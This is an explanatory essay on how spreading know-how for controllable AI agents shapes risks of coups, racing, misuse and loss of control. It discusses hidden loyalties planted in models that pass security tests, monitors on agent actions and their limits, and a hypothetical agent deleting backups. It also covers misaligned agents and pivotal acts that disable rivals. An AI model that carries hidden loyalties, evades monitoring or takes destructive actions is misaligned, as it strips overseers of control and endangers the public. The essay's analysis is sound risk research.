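# How the spread of know-how for building controllable AI agents affects risk and racing

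## What is a controllable AI agent, and what must one know to build it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little human input. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent told to fix a company's slow website will read the code, run tests, try a repair, check the result and start again if the repair fails. The agent's holder is the person, company or state whose instructions it follows. The agent is controllable if it reliably does what the holder wants, whether the holder's aims are good or bad, and the holder can correct or stop it.

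Controllable AI agents are useful to almost anyone, and companies and states are competing to build better ones. A holder far ahead of everyone else might use obedient agents to take power. If the know-how for building them spreads, some holder may eventually misuse an agent or lose control of one. Precautions against one of these outcomes can make the other more likely. Secrecy, for example, keeps the know-how from reckless groups but also protects the leader's lead. Developers who fear that a rival will overtake them may also cut short the work that keeps agents under control.

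Suppose a laboratory has learned how to build an agent that usually completes, without help, assignments that would take a skilled engineer or scientist a month. The effect on everyone else depends on how much of the laboratory's achievement others can copy, and on whether one, five or fifty groups end up with such an agent.

### How developers build an agent

The work starts with pre-training, in which developers feed billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material to a neural network, a large web of simple computing units. A training program adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units to reduce the network's errors. These strengths, called weights, are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run and alter it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science with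 guidance from over a hundred experts, that pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pre-training produces a base model, which holds a great deal of information about the world but mostly continues whatever text it receives.

Reinforcement learning turns the base model into an agent that can complete tasks. The developers set it tasks, score its attempts and adjust the weights so that the kinds of step that led to high scores become more likely. Scoring is the hard part. A program can immediately check whether repaired code passes its tests, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, links the gains in coding and mathematics to such automatic checks. The choice of a new research direction has no such quick check. The article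 also describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found none of the designs useful. A laboratory that wants an agent for month-long assignments therefore needs tasks that are long and realistic but that it can still score. Working out how to make them is probably a good part of what it has to learn.

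The last part of an agent is the tools and software around the model, which developers call scaffolding. The software shows the model the state of the task, and the model writes out a next step. The software then carries out that step in a web browser or on a computer and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done. Scaffolding also gives the model a memory for details it would otherwise lose. The quality of the scaffolding matters. Bengio and colleagues note that some of the scientific advances made with AI came less from the raw power of the latest models than from integrating the parts well.

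Agents in late 2026 fall short of a month of expert work, but estimates of the gap depend on how it is measured. METR measures a model's time horizon, which Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, explains as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model's chance of success reaches a set level, such as 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in putting the leading models at about a work week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. If that trend continues, they would reach a month after two more doublings, in about seven months. Agents do less well when assessed on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update on the company's own research,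 estimates that agents complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks at the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that the benchmark charts mislead. A milder reading is that the charts describe performance on tidy tasks, while much expert work is messier.

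### What "controllable" means

The usual term for one part of control, intent alignment, comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he defined an intent-aligned AI system as one that is "trying to do what you want it to do", and called a system misaligned if it is not trying to do that. The definition covers the system's aims but not its competence. Suppose a laboratory tells its agent to cut computing costs by a third, and the agent deletes the backups because it has misjudged what the staff care about. The agent is intent-aligned, because it was trying to carry out the order, but it is hardly controllable. Conversely, an agent with aims of its own may follow orders while its holder watches it closely and can switch it off, but it is controllable only as long as those checks hold.

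An AI agent is harder to control when it works unsupervised for a month than for an hour, because the person directing it sees the outcome late and a misunderstanding on the second day affects all the work that follows. Misunderstandings are still common. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

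Obedience to a holder is also different from having good values. An intent-aligned agent will try to break into a hospital's network if its holder orders it to, while an agent with good values would refuse, even if the order came from its own developer. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* (2024), expects the first very capable systems to be obedient, though he hopes he is wrong. He argues that the people who run AI projects somewhat prefer their own values to the average of everyone's, and that obedience also looks easier to train and lets the holder correct mistakes along the way.

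One reader replied to Herd that if a system followed instructions, someone could instruct it to do the right thing. That is true, but it helps only if whoever has the system wants to give that instruction. Another reader argued that anyone who downloads a model's weights can train away its good values with little loss of ability. If so, building good values into an agent constrains customers who use it through the developer's service, but not anyone who has the weights.

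### What a builder needs

A laboratory needs know-how, data and compute to produce a model's weights. These four differ a good deal in how easily another group can copy them.

| | What it is | What a copy costs |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how | The methods, data recipes and practical experience needed to build an agent | Almost nothing for the written part; practice or experienced staff for the rest |
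| Data | The text, images, worked examples and scored tasks used in training | Almost nothing, once someone has collected and cleaned it |
| Compute | The computing power used to train and run models | The full price, since every group must buy or rent its own chips |
| Weights | The numbers that make up the trained model | Almost nothing, since they are a file |

A thief who copies the weights of the agent that can do a month of work has that agent at once. So does anyone who downloads it, if the laboratory releases it as an open-weight model, whose weights are free to take. Both avoid the cost of building a leading system from scratch, which Bengio and colleagues put at hundreds of millions of dollars. But having the weights does not give them the ability to build the next agent. When the laboratory moves on to an agent that can do a year of work, the copied agent stays roughly where it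 was, apart from whatever its new holder can add by further training. Know-how takes longer to produce results, because a group that acquires it must still find the chips and carry out the training, but it remains useful from one generation of agents to the next. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can partly substitute for both weights and know-how.

Compute also matters after training, because it limits how much work a holder can get from an agent. If the laboratory has enough chips to run a thousand copies for a month, it gets a thousand months of expert work, or about 83 years. A group with the same weights but only enough chips for ten copies gets ten months.

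Better know-how also reduces the compute needed for a given result. Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts that training methods will use compute two to six times more efficiently each year. At a threefold yearly gain, a training run that needs 90,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years. This is one reason know-how can still be dangerous when chips are scarce.

Some know-how is easy to write down in papers, code, training settings and internal reports, and rivals can acquire it by reading them. Companies' efforts to keep such material private give some idea of its value. When METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions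 removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders cannot check that judgement without seeing the redacted material, but it suggests that a few published pages could be worth something to a competitor.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. An engineer who has watched many training runs may notice early that one is going wrong, and a colleague may sense which tasks a model will learn to cheat on. They can pass on some of this by working alongside others, but less of it in writing. A group that had read everything a laboratory ever wrote might still waste months on failed runs, and might gain more by hiring one of the laboratory's engineers. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the know-how is tacit because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the public knows little about how companies develop most of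 the advanced models.

Agents may shift some of this know-how from people into model weights. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026) defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. The November update gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Where an agent can do such work, anyone who copies its weights also acquires part of the know-how. The low success rates show that people still hold much of it, and people also set the research priorities. If an agent could do a month of AI research, more of the know-how would be in its weights, which would then be worth stealing for what a follower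 could learn from them as well as for the work they could do.

### Three dangers that people often confuse

AI agents pose separate dangers, with separate causes, depending on whether one holder has an obedient agent, many holders have obedient agents, or an agent obeys nobody.

When there is a single holder, the agent works properly and the risk comes from the holder's aims. If only the laboratory has the agent that can do a month of work, its directors command expert labour on a scale no one else can match, and outsiders have no comparable agents to counter the laboratory's.

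With many holders, there can again be danger even if every agent works properly. It comes from the holders with the worst aims or poorest judgement, and from what holders do out of fear of one another. Herd compares the extreme case to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if nobody attacked. In his version, the number of players keeps growing, and they meet only once, so nobody can punish an attack in a later round. He thinks a handful of governments might survive this situation for a while, as the nine nuclear-armed states have so far avoided nuclear war, but not indefinitely.

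An agent that obeys nobody is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its holder did not intend. Christiano's stock example on AXRP is a system that pursues a future with a lot of paperclips, when humanity wants to flourish. The holder's character matters much less with such an agent, because either a conscientious laboratory or a criminal gang could lose control of it.

Better control methods make misaligned agents less likely, but they can also make agents obey whoever holds them, including someone ambitious or malicious. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power artificial superintelligence would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any system goes rogue. He thinks people who find a rogue system implausible mistakenly dismiss this larger risk, and that much alignment work, though well meant, speeds progress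 towards catastrophic capabilities. Whether such work does harm on balance depends on what developers would do without it. If they would anyway build agents that can do a month of work, less alignment work would leave the world with much the same agents and weaker control over them.

As more groups have the agent, some dangers grow and others shrink. A single group has the best chance of dominating everyone else, but control can fail in only one place. If five groups of similar strength have the agent, domination is harder. They form only ten pairs, few enough that they could all monitor one another and sign an agreement, but each group now has four rivals and a reason to hurry. Fifty groups form 1,225 pairs, and an agreement that every group keeps is hard to imagine. It is also much more likely that at least one group is malicious or careless, and control has to succeed in fifty places.

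Counting the groups that have the know-how can still mislead, because a builder also needs other things, such as chips. Suppose all fifty groups know how to build the agent, but one of them owns most of the chips. That group may run a hundred thousand copies while the others run a few hundred each, so it may still be able to dominate them.

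## How could a single controlled agent be the main danger?

The case for fearing a single holder starts from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A usurper needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep the state running, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev, but special forces commanders would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If controllable agents did the work of soldiers and officials, a usurper would no longer have to persuade people to cooperate.

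In *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) conclude that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over an established democracy. They are writing about AI that is more broadly capable than people, which nobody has built yet.

### Coups that need few people

One route they describe is a workforce loyal to a single leader. A head of government replaces officials, analysts and eventually soldiers with agents, perhaps with the honest aim of saving money. Human officials swear loyalty to a constitution, and some of them act on it, but agents obey whomever their developers or administrators tell them to obey. If that is the head of government personally, nobody in the chain of command can refuse an unlawful order. Loyal agents could probably take over first in the offices that watch dissidents or freeze bank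 accounts, because that work needs only software, while an army would also need robots or drones.

AI companies already run large workforces of less capable agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Such checks may catch an agent that strays from its instructions. If a company's leaders gave a bad instruction to 30,000 human engineers, at least one of them would probably disclose it. The checks on agents would do little about such an instruction unless someone other than the leaders decided what the monitor blocks.

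People who build agents but do not command an army could seize power through hidden loyalties. A developer trains a model to behave normally almost all the time but to serve a particular person in response to a certain signal or situation. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass their security tests and carry out a coup after the army has deployed them. Testers have to find deliberately hidden behaviour without knowing what triggers it. If agents later help to train their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. The plot still needs at least one skilled insider, and it may leave traces in the training data. Independent audits might find those traces, so a plotter who runs the laboratory has a reason to keep auditors away.

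The remaining route is exclusive access. A few people in a laboratory or government get a far stronger system before anyone else and use its help with hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design to gather power until they can stage a coup. The gap between what insiders and outsiders can use is enough for this, without anyone dismissing the civil service or tampering with a model beforehand. Some gap already exists. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford, another commentator on AI, as saying that the companies have internal models more powerful than the ones they sell. Rules that restrict access to dangerous systems can widen the gap, even when their purpose is safety.

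An executive could also combine the routes by using exclusive access to plant hidden loyalties in the agents that a government is about to buy.

### How a lead can grow

Exclusive access lasts only until others catch up, so a plotter may have little time. But if agents can do AI research, the first laboratory to have them may pull further ahead while its rivals are still trying to build their own. Its lead could eventually become what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let it dominate all rivals.

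In an example with invented numbers, a laboratory is six months of ordinary progress ahead of its nearest rival when it builds agents that make its research run four times as fast. The rival, still working at ordinary speed, needs six months to build the same agents. In that time the laboratory makes 6 × 4 = 24 months of ordinary progress, so its lead grows from six months of ordinary progress to 24. Both then work at four times ordinary speed. If nothing else changes, the rival stays six calendar months behind, but each of those months now contains four times as much progress.

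At the recent rate Faisal gives, a doubling every 3.6 months, 24 months of progress would make the tasks that agents can complete about a hundred times longer. If the rival's agents could complete assignments that take a person a month, the laboratory's could complete ones that take more than eight years. This is a crude extrapolation from tidy tasks, but it explains why a six-month lead could alarm a rival.

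The result depends heavily on what the rival does. If the rival doubles its research speed with weaker agents, it reaches the laboratory's old position in three months, and the lead is then 12 months of ordinary progress. If it steals the new agent's weights after one month, the lead is only four months, less than at the start. If the laboratory's agents keep improving and raise its speed from four times to eight, the gap would widen again.

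Anthropic's figures for 2026 give some idea of how close this is. The company estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. On the Epoch AI scale used for the estimate, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, "leads" is the second-highest level. It means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured.

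Anthropic reported these numbers itself, drawing on internal records that include Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risk. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will let independent evaluators inside the company monitor such figures.

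Even if agents did 26% of the work instantly, the whole would run only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74) if the rest took as long as before. To make it four times as fast, agents would have to remove three quarters of the time. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the total gain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports such a limit at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. The 26% figure leaves out some of the benefit, though, because Claude also helps with most of the work that it does not lead.

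Direct estimates of speed are higher. According to Mowshowitz, the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, but did not report a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. METR's November assessment, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks this already crosses the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy.

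If the hypothetical laboratory worked twice as fast as usual, its six-month lead would become 12 months, or between about eight and 18 months across METR's range. METR is independent of Anthropic but relied on the company's internal data, and it writes that much of the evidence had several plausible readings. It observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who says that many of METR's conclusions match his own. By his account, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So leads may already be growing, though there is no sign yet of a fourfold speed-up. A rival that used agents for its own research would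 cancel part of the gain.

### Stopping everyone else

A holder with a large enough lead could try to prevent anyone else from building comparable agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, calls this a pivotal act. His example in *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a system that destroys the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, though he offers it as a stand-in rather than a plan. Less conspicuously, agents could break into rival laboratories' networks and sabotage their training runs.

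The argument for a pivotal act rests on the danger of many actors holding powerful agents. The leader cannot prevent that spread just by holding back. According to The Next Web, Anthropic itself reasons that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads. A treaty might prevent the spread, but treaties take years and the leader's advantage may last months. Someone who accepts all this might feel obliged to attempt a pivotal act while it is still possible, so a conscientious holder could end up attempting much the same thing as a power-hungry one.

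The attempt could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as able as the most competent people in every cognitive field. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack first, particularly if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use the advantage. Anyone able to shut down every other AI programme could probably coerce other states in other ways too, and those states would have only a promise that this would not happen. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a government that believes AI could soon locate its missile submarines and mobile launchers may be quick to fire in a crisis, even if the belief is wrong.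 Herd, too, expects that unless AI improves very fast, a pivotal act would be either risky or bloody.

The holder would also risk everything on its control over the agents. It would have to give them more reach than any agent had before, while they were new and untested on anything comparable. It could hardly rely on a large human staff to check them, because many people might refuse to take part. If the agents turned out to be misaligned, they would already have disabled the systems that might have opposed them.

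Even a successful pivotal act might not last. In discussing sabotage between states, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that better algorithms and chips would keep reducing the scale of equipment needed, until developers could advance without large data centres. A pivotal act that wrecked today's data centres would likewise delay development by some years, after which smaller and better hidden projects could do the same work. To keep the ban in force, the holder would have to watch laboratories, and perhaps ordinary computers, everywhere and indefinitely, so a single act meant to make the world safe would lead to permanent global policing by one holder.

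### Would the lead be decisive?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think advocates of racing are too confident that a long enough lead brings domination, an assumption granted so far. They picture progress as a series of capability levels. Advocates seem to assume that at some level, AI will defeat anyone whose AI is one level lower. Winning may instead require level 30 against level 15, and a lead that large is hard to build. Catching up tends to take fewer resources than pushing ahead, since followers can use distillation and the leader may face diminishing returns on extra compute and data.

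Turning better AI into military force also takes time. An agent might design a drone in an afternoon, but its holder still has to manufacture the drones in large numbers, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent. A sudden victory over a nuclear-armed state therefore looks doubtful. These obstacles would give less protection to a small state, or to any state if the agent's holder had years to build factories.

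Rivals would also act against the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that AI companies reach about level two or three on a five-level security scale, and that only level five would hold off the most determined operations by well-resourced states. A state that was falling behind could steal the leader's weights, sabotage a training run or, in the extreme, fire missiles at the data centre. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose making the threat of sabotage a policy, so that every major power knows a bid for dominance would provoke it.

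Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that none of these considerations is conclusive. AI may help the leader secure its networks, and nobody knows how far a rival would go. The rival might also notice the lead too late, since AI is, as Rendall and colleagues remark, harder to count than planes or missiles, and the leader could keep its strongest models and the evidence of its speed inside the company. Or the rival might mistake ordinary activity at a data centre for a threat and attack it. Sabotage therefore makes a decisive advantage less likely, but it doesn't make the world much safer, because it replaces some of the risk of domination with a risk of war.

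Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use invented payoffs to show how these doubts affect the reasons for racing. Only the order of the payoffs matters. Each column keeps the changes from the columns before it.

| Outcome for one state | As advocates of racing see it | With the dangers of a race | With doubts about a decisive advantage | With gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival does not | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
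| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its rival races and it does not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The advocates think a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that this stops being true once the decisive advantage is in doubt, because a state whose rival holds back then gets a payoff of 3 whether or not it races. This changes little, since racing is still no worse than holding back in that case, and still better if the rival races. Doubts about a decisive advantage lower the value of winning, but they don't remove the reason to race without some prospect of agreement. That reason disappears only once there are also gains from cooperation, and then only for a state that trusts its rival to hold back.

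Another objection is that if AI research accelerates enough to produce an enormous lead, the leader will be working fast and with less caution, and so is more likely to lose control of its agents. An advantage is decisive for a person or a state only if they still control the agents. Haste therefore lowers the chance that one holder ends up dominating everyone, but only by raising the chance that the agents obey nobody.

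Most of these objections concern one state's power over another, but a coup at home needs much less power. A president or an executive who wants to rule one country only needs stronger agents than that country's courts, legislature and citizens have, and does not have to defeat foreign armies. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights, the legislature still has no comparable agent. Foreign sabotage might interrupt a coup, but few citizens would want to depend on it.

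At home, the main obstacle is that institutions may resist. Judges can rule against a usurper, soldiers can stay in barracks, and a government can arrest a company's directors or cut off its electricity. This is a serious obstacle for a laboratory, which has no army and depends on the state for its physical security. It is a weaker one for a head of government, who can replace the people in those institutions with loyal agents. Because institutions resist through their people, success depends largely on whether those people act before agents have taken over most of the work.

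Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose measures to keep such refusals possible. Developers would build agents that refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and would let auditors search for hidden loyalties. Governments would buy the agents for critical work from several independent suppliers, so that no one developer could subvert them all. Laboratories would also share their strongest systems with several bodies, including some that could check the government. This would end exclusive access but increase the number of organizations that have the systems.

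## Why might many holders of the know-how be more dangerous than one?

Several organizations with strong agents can check one another, but each might also start a war, arm a criminal group or lose control of its agents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists four sources of catastrophe from advanced AI: loss of control, misuse by rogue actors, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in, in which a repressive regime becomes permanent. A single dominant holder mainly raises the risk of lock-in, while the spread of know-how mainly raises the risk of misuse and perhaps of war.

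In August 2024, Seth Herd argued in *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* that the spread of this know-how could end in disaster even if every agent obeys its holder. He expects the first very capable systems to follow orders, but thinks their holders probably won't stop others from building the same thing. The number of holders would then grow until one of them attacks, and the first to attack would probably win. Herd calls this scenario "frighteningly likely", though not inevitable.

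### From obedient agents to disaster

Because an obedient agent leaves the decision to attack to its holder, the outcome depends on who the holders are and what they fear. The first holders could prevent any further spread with a pivotal act, but Herd doubts that they will, because the attempt would be risky or bloody unless AI improves very fast, and the people in charge may lack the nerve. One reader of Herd's essay expected companies to leave their rivals alone because interference would be risky, probably illegal and none of their business. Governments are more likely to try, and Herd thinks it naive to expect them not to grab such power while they can.

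If nobody stops the others, the number of holders grows. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others can too. He reasons that chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so ever weaker actors with ever smaller shares of the world's compute can do what only the leader could do before. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay this, unless progress in both chips and software stopped completely. The figures are his judgement rather than the result of a calculation, but the argument depends only on the number of holders growing.

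The argument depends mostly on the claim that whoever attacks first probably wins. Herd argues that, in general, explosions are harder to stop than to set off by surprise. He imagines a holder who tells an agent to hide, build factories that can copy themselves, and use them to improve its own intelligence and weapons until it has a plan that will work. The factories could be underground or, if necessary, in space. If they doubled their output every month, a holder who began six months before anyone else would have 64 times as much capacity as the others when they began. The attack might use drones against the rivals' data centres and the people who control them, or faked messages that set off nuclear launches.

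A race to attack first also favours ruthless holders, because they can act on the first plan that works while holders who object to killing millions have to wait for a less deadly one. Herd therefore expects extinction or a permanent dystopia if vicious holders attack while better ones hope for peace.

### Why peaceful holders might still attack

Suppose five holders are in the prisoner's dilemma that Herd describes. If they all hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If anyone attacks, those who held back get 0. A lone attacker gets 4, but if several attack, they get only 1 each, because the war ruins most of what they were fighting over. Each holder therefore does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but if they all attack, each gets 1 instead of 3.

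No one can punish a successful attack, because it ends the contest between the holders. Each week, holders can attack or wait, but waiting only exposes them to the same danger of attack the next week.

Many holders would rather live in peace than rule what is left after an attack, which changes the game. Suppose a lone attacker gets a payoff of 2, less than the 3 that peace brings. A holder who is certain that the others will hold back now does the same. For an uncertain holder, the expected payoff is 3*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from attacking, where *q* is the chance that all the others hold back. Holding back is better only if *q* is above one half.

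The probability *q* falls as the number of holders grows. If a holder is 98% sure of each of the others separately, *q* is 0.98⁴, or about 92%, with five holders, and 0.98⁴⁹, or about 37%, with fifty. Attacking becomes the better choice when the thirty-sixth holder arrives, even though nobody has become more aggressive or less trustworthy and every holder would prefer peace. In practice the change might come sooner, since a holder who can do this calculation knows that the others can do it too.

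### What the number of holders does to the risk

A holder can also cause a catastrophe without expecting to win anything, through malice or by accident. Suppose each holder independently has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. With *n* holders, the risk of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ⁿ, which is about 39.5% for five holders and about 99.3% for fifty. If the number of holders instead grows by five each year, from five in the first year to fifty in the tenth, the risk is about 94%.

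Nobody has measured the 1%, and independence is also an assumption. The table shows how much the result changes under other assumptions, which are invented too.

| Assumption about the holders | One holder | Five holders | Fifty holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe | 9.6% | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| The 1% comes from a single cause that affects all of them at once | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
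| The yearly chance is the same for all, but equally likely to be 2% or zero | 9.1% | 31.8% | 50.0% |
| A common defence stops nine in ten catastrophes | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| Each of the other holders has a separate 10% chance of stopping a catastrophe | 9.6% | 28.0% | 2.8% |

If all fifty holders run copies of the same model with the same hidden flaw, their failures could plausibly have a single cause. The number of copies then does not affect whether the flaw does harm, although a failure in fifty places at once would be harder to contain.

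Uncertainty about the rate also matters a lot. If the true rate is equally likely to be 2% or zero, fifty holders bring the risk to 50%, and more holders can't raise it. Having many holders makes disaster almost certain only for someone who is already confident that each of them poses a real risk.

Some connections between holders increase the risk. If every pair has a 0.01% yearly chance of unintentionally starting a catastrophic war, the risk of such a war over ten years is about 1% with five holders (ten pairs) and about 71% with fifty (1,225 pairs).

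Restraint lowers the risk, but how much depends on where it comes from. If all fifty holders are subject to a common defence that stops nine catastrophes in ten, the risk is still 39.4%. The defence would have to stop 98% of catastrophes to make fifty holders as safe as one holder without it. But if each additional holder brings a separate chance of stopping the others, the risk eventually falls as the number of holders grows, because an attacker among fifty holders has to get past 49 rivals. Much of the disagreement over Herd's argument is about whether holders would restrain one another in this way, or whether an attack that surprised one of them would surprise them all.

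### Easy nuclear bombs

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason to expect that if enough people hold the know-how, someone will do with it what almost nobody else would. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Using it in a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough.

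Szilard would want to keep this secret, but persuading other physicists to stop publishing would mean telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the American government banned nuclear physics, students shut out of their field would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would also discover it independently. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments might try to confiscate all glass and batteries after the first cities were destroyed, using constant surveillance and savage punishments.

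Three conditions lead to ruin in this story, and Bostrom calls them together the semi-anarchic default condition. States cannot watch their own people closely enough to stop a small group from acting. No world authority can reliably settle problems between states when their vital security is at stake. People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

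How many people must have the technology for it to be dangerous depends on how much damage one of them can do. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the result is one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, but if it is a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. The risk also depends on who has the technology. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, fifty holders chosen at random would almost certainly include no such person, while a country of 50 million would have about fifty. So if each of fifty laboratories or governments poses a 1% yearly risk, that risk has to come mostly from accidents, fear or ambition, because people bent on destruction are too rare to account for it.

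Bostrom describes a separate scenario, driven by fear and ambition, that he calls a safe first strike. From the mid-1960s, each superpower could count on enough of its missiles, particularly those on submarines, surviving an attack to destroy the attacker in return. If submarines had been easy to track and launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have come through almost unharmed, and mutual fear could have started a war that neither wanted. A handful of states with ordinary motives would be enough to create this danger.

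Herd's argument combines the two scenarios. The number of holders grows, as with easy bombs, and he believes that the first attacker wins, as with a safe first strike. If he is right about the first strike, five holders may already be too many. If he is wrong, rare malicious holders are still a danger, but it becomes serious only when the know-how has spread widely.

The comparison with easy bombs is imperfect because nobody can build a leading AI agent from household materials. The need for chips may limit the number of holders, as the need for uranium did with the bomb. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving the world towards easy bombs, and warns about the drawbacks of relying too much on government to prevent them.

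### Would the first attacker really win?

Herd asked his readers to convince him that he was wrong, and one pointed out that two of his claims conflict. Attacking first brings a lasting gain only if it leaves the attacker able to stop anyone else from building a rival system. But an attack that does this is a pivotal act, which Herd had said would be difficult.

Herd largely accepted the point, but answered that an act can succeed and still be bloody and dangerous. Decent holders may therefore put it off until it can only be done with far more harm, or until the worst of the holders does it. This answer saves the argument by changing it, so that the number of holders matters mainly because a larger group is more likely to include someone prepared to do what the leader would not. A leader with enough resolve could avoid the problem, but the world would then have to trust that leader.

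Another reader questioned Herd's comparison with the nine nuclear-armed states, arguing that additional nuclear powers seem to have strengthened deterrence because everyone else is a natural ally against an aggressor. This is the case in the last row of the table, where fifty holders are safer than five. Herd has replied to a similar argument elsewhere that deterrence works only if the victims survive the attack, can punish the attacker, and can monitor everything the attacker might use. A superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, could hide factories and invent weapons that nobody has prepared for.

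Deterrence looks stronger for the agents likely to come first, because a hidden build-up large enough to defeat everyone would need power, materials and chips, and the larger it grew, the more likely someone would notice it. Herd's reply fully applies only to systems that don't depend on supply chains others can observe. The nuclear record is weak evidence either way, because nine states are too few to show what fifty would do, and Bostrom notes that some scholars credit luck for the absence of a nuclear war.

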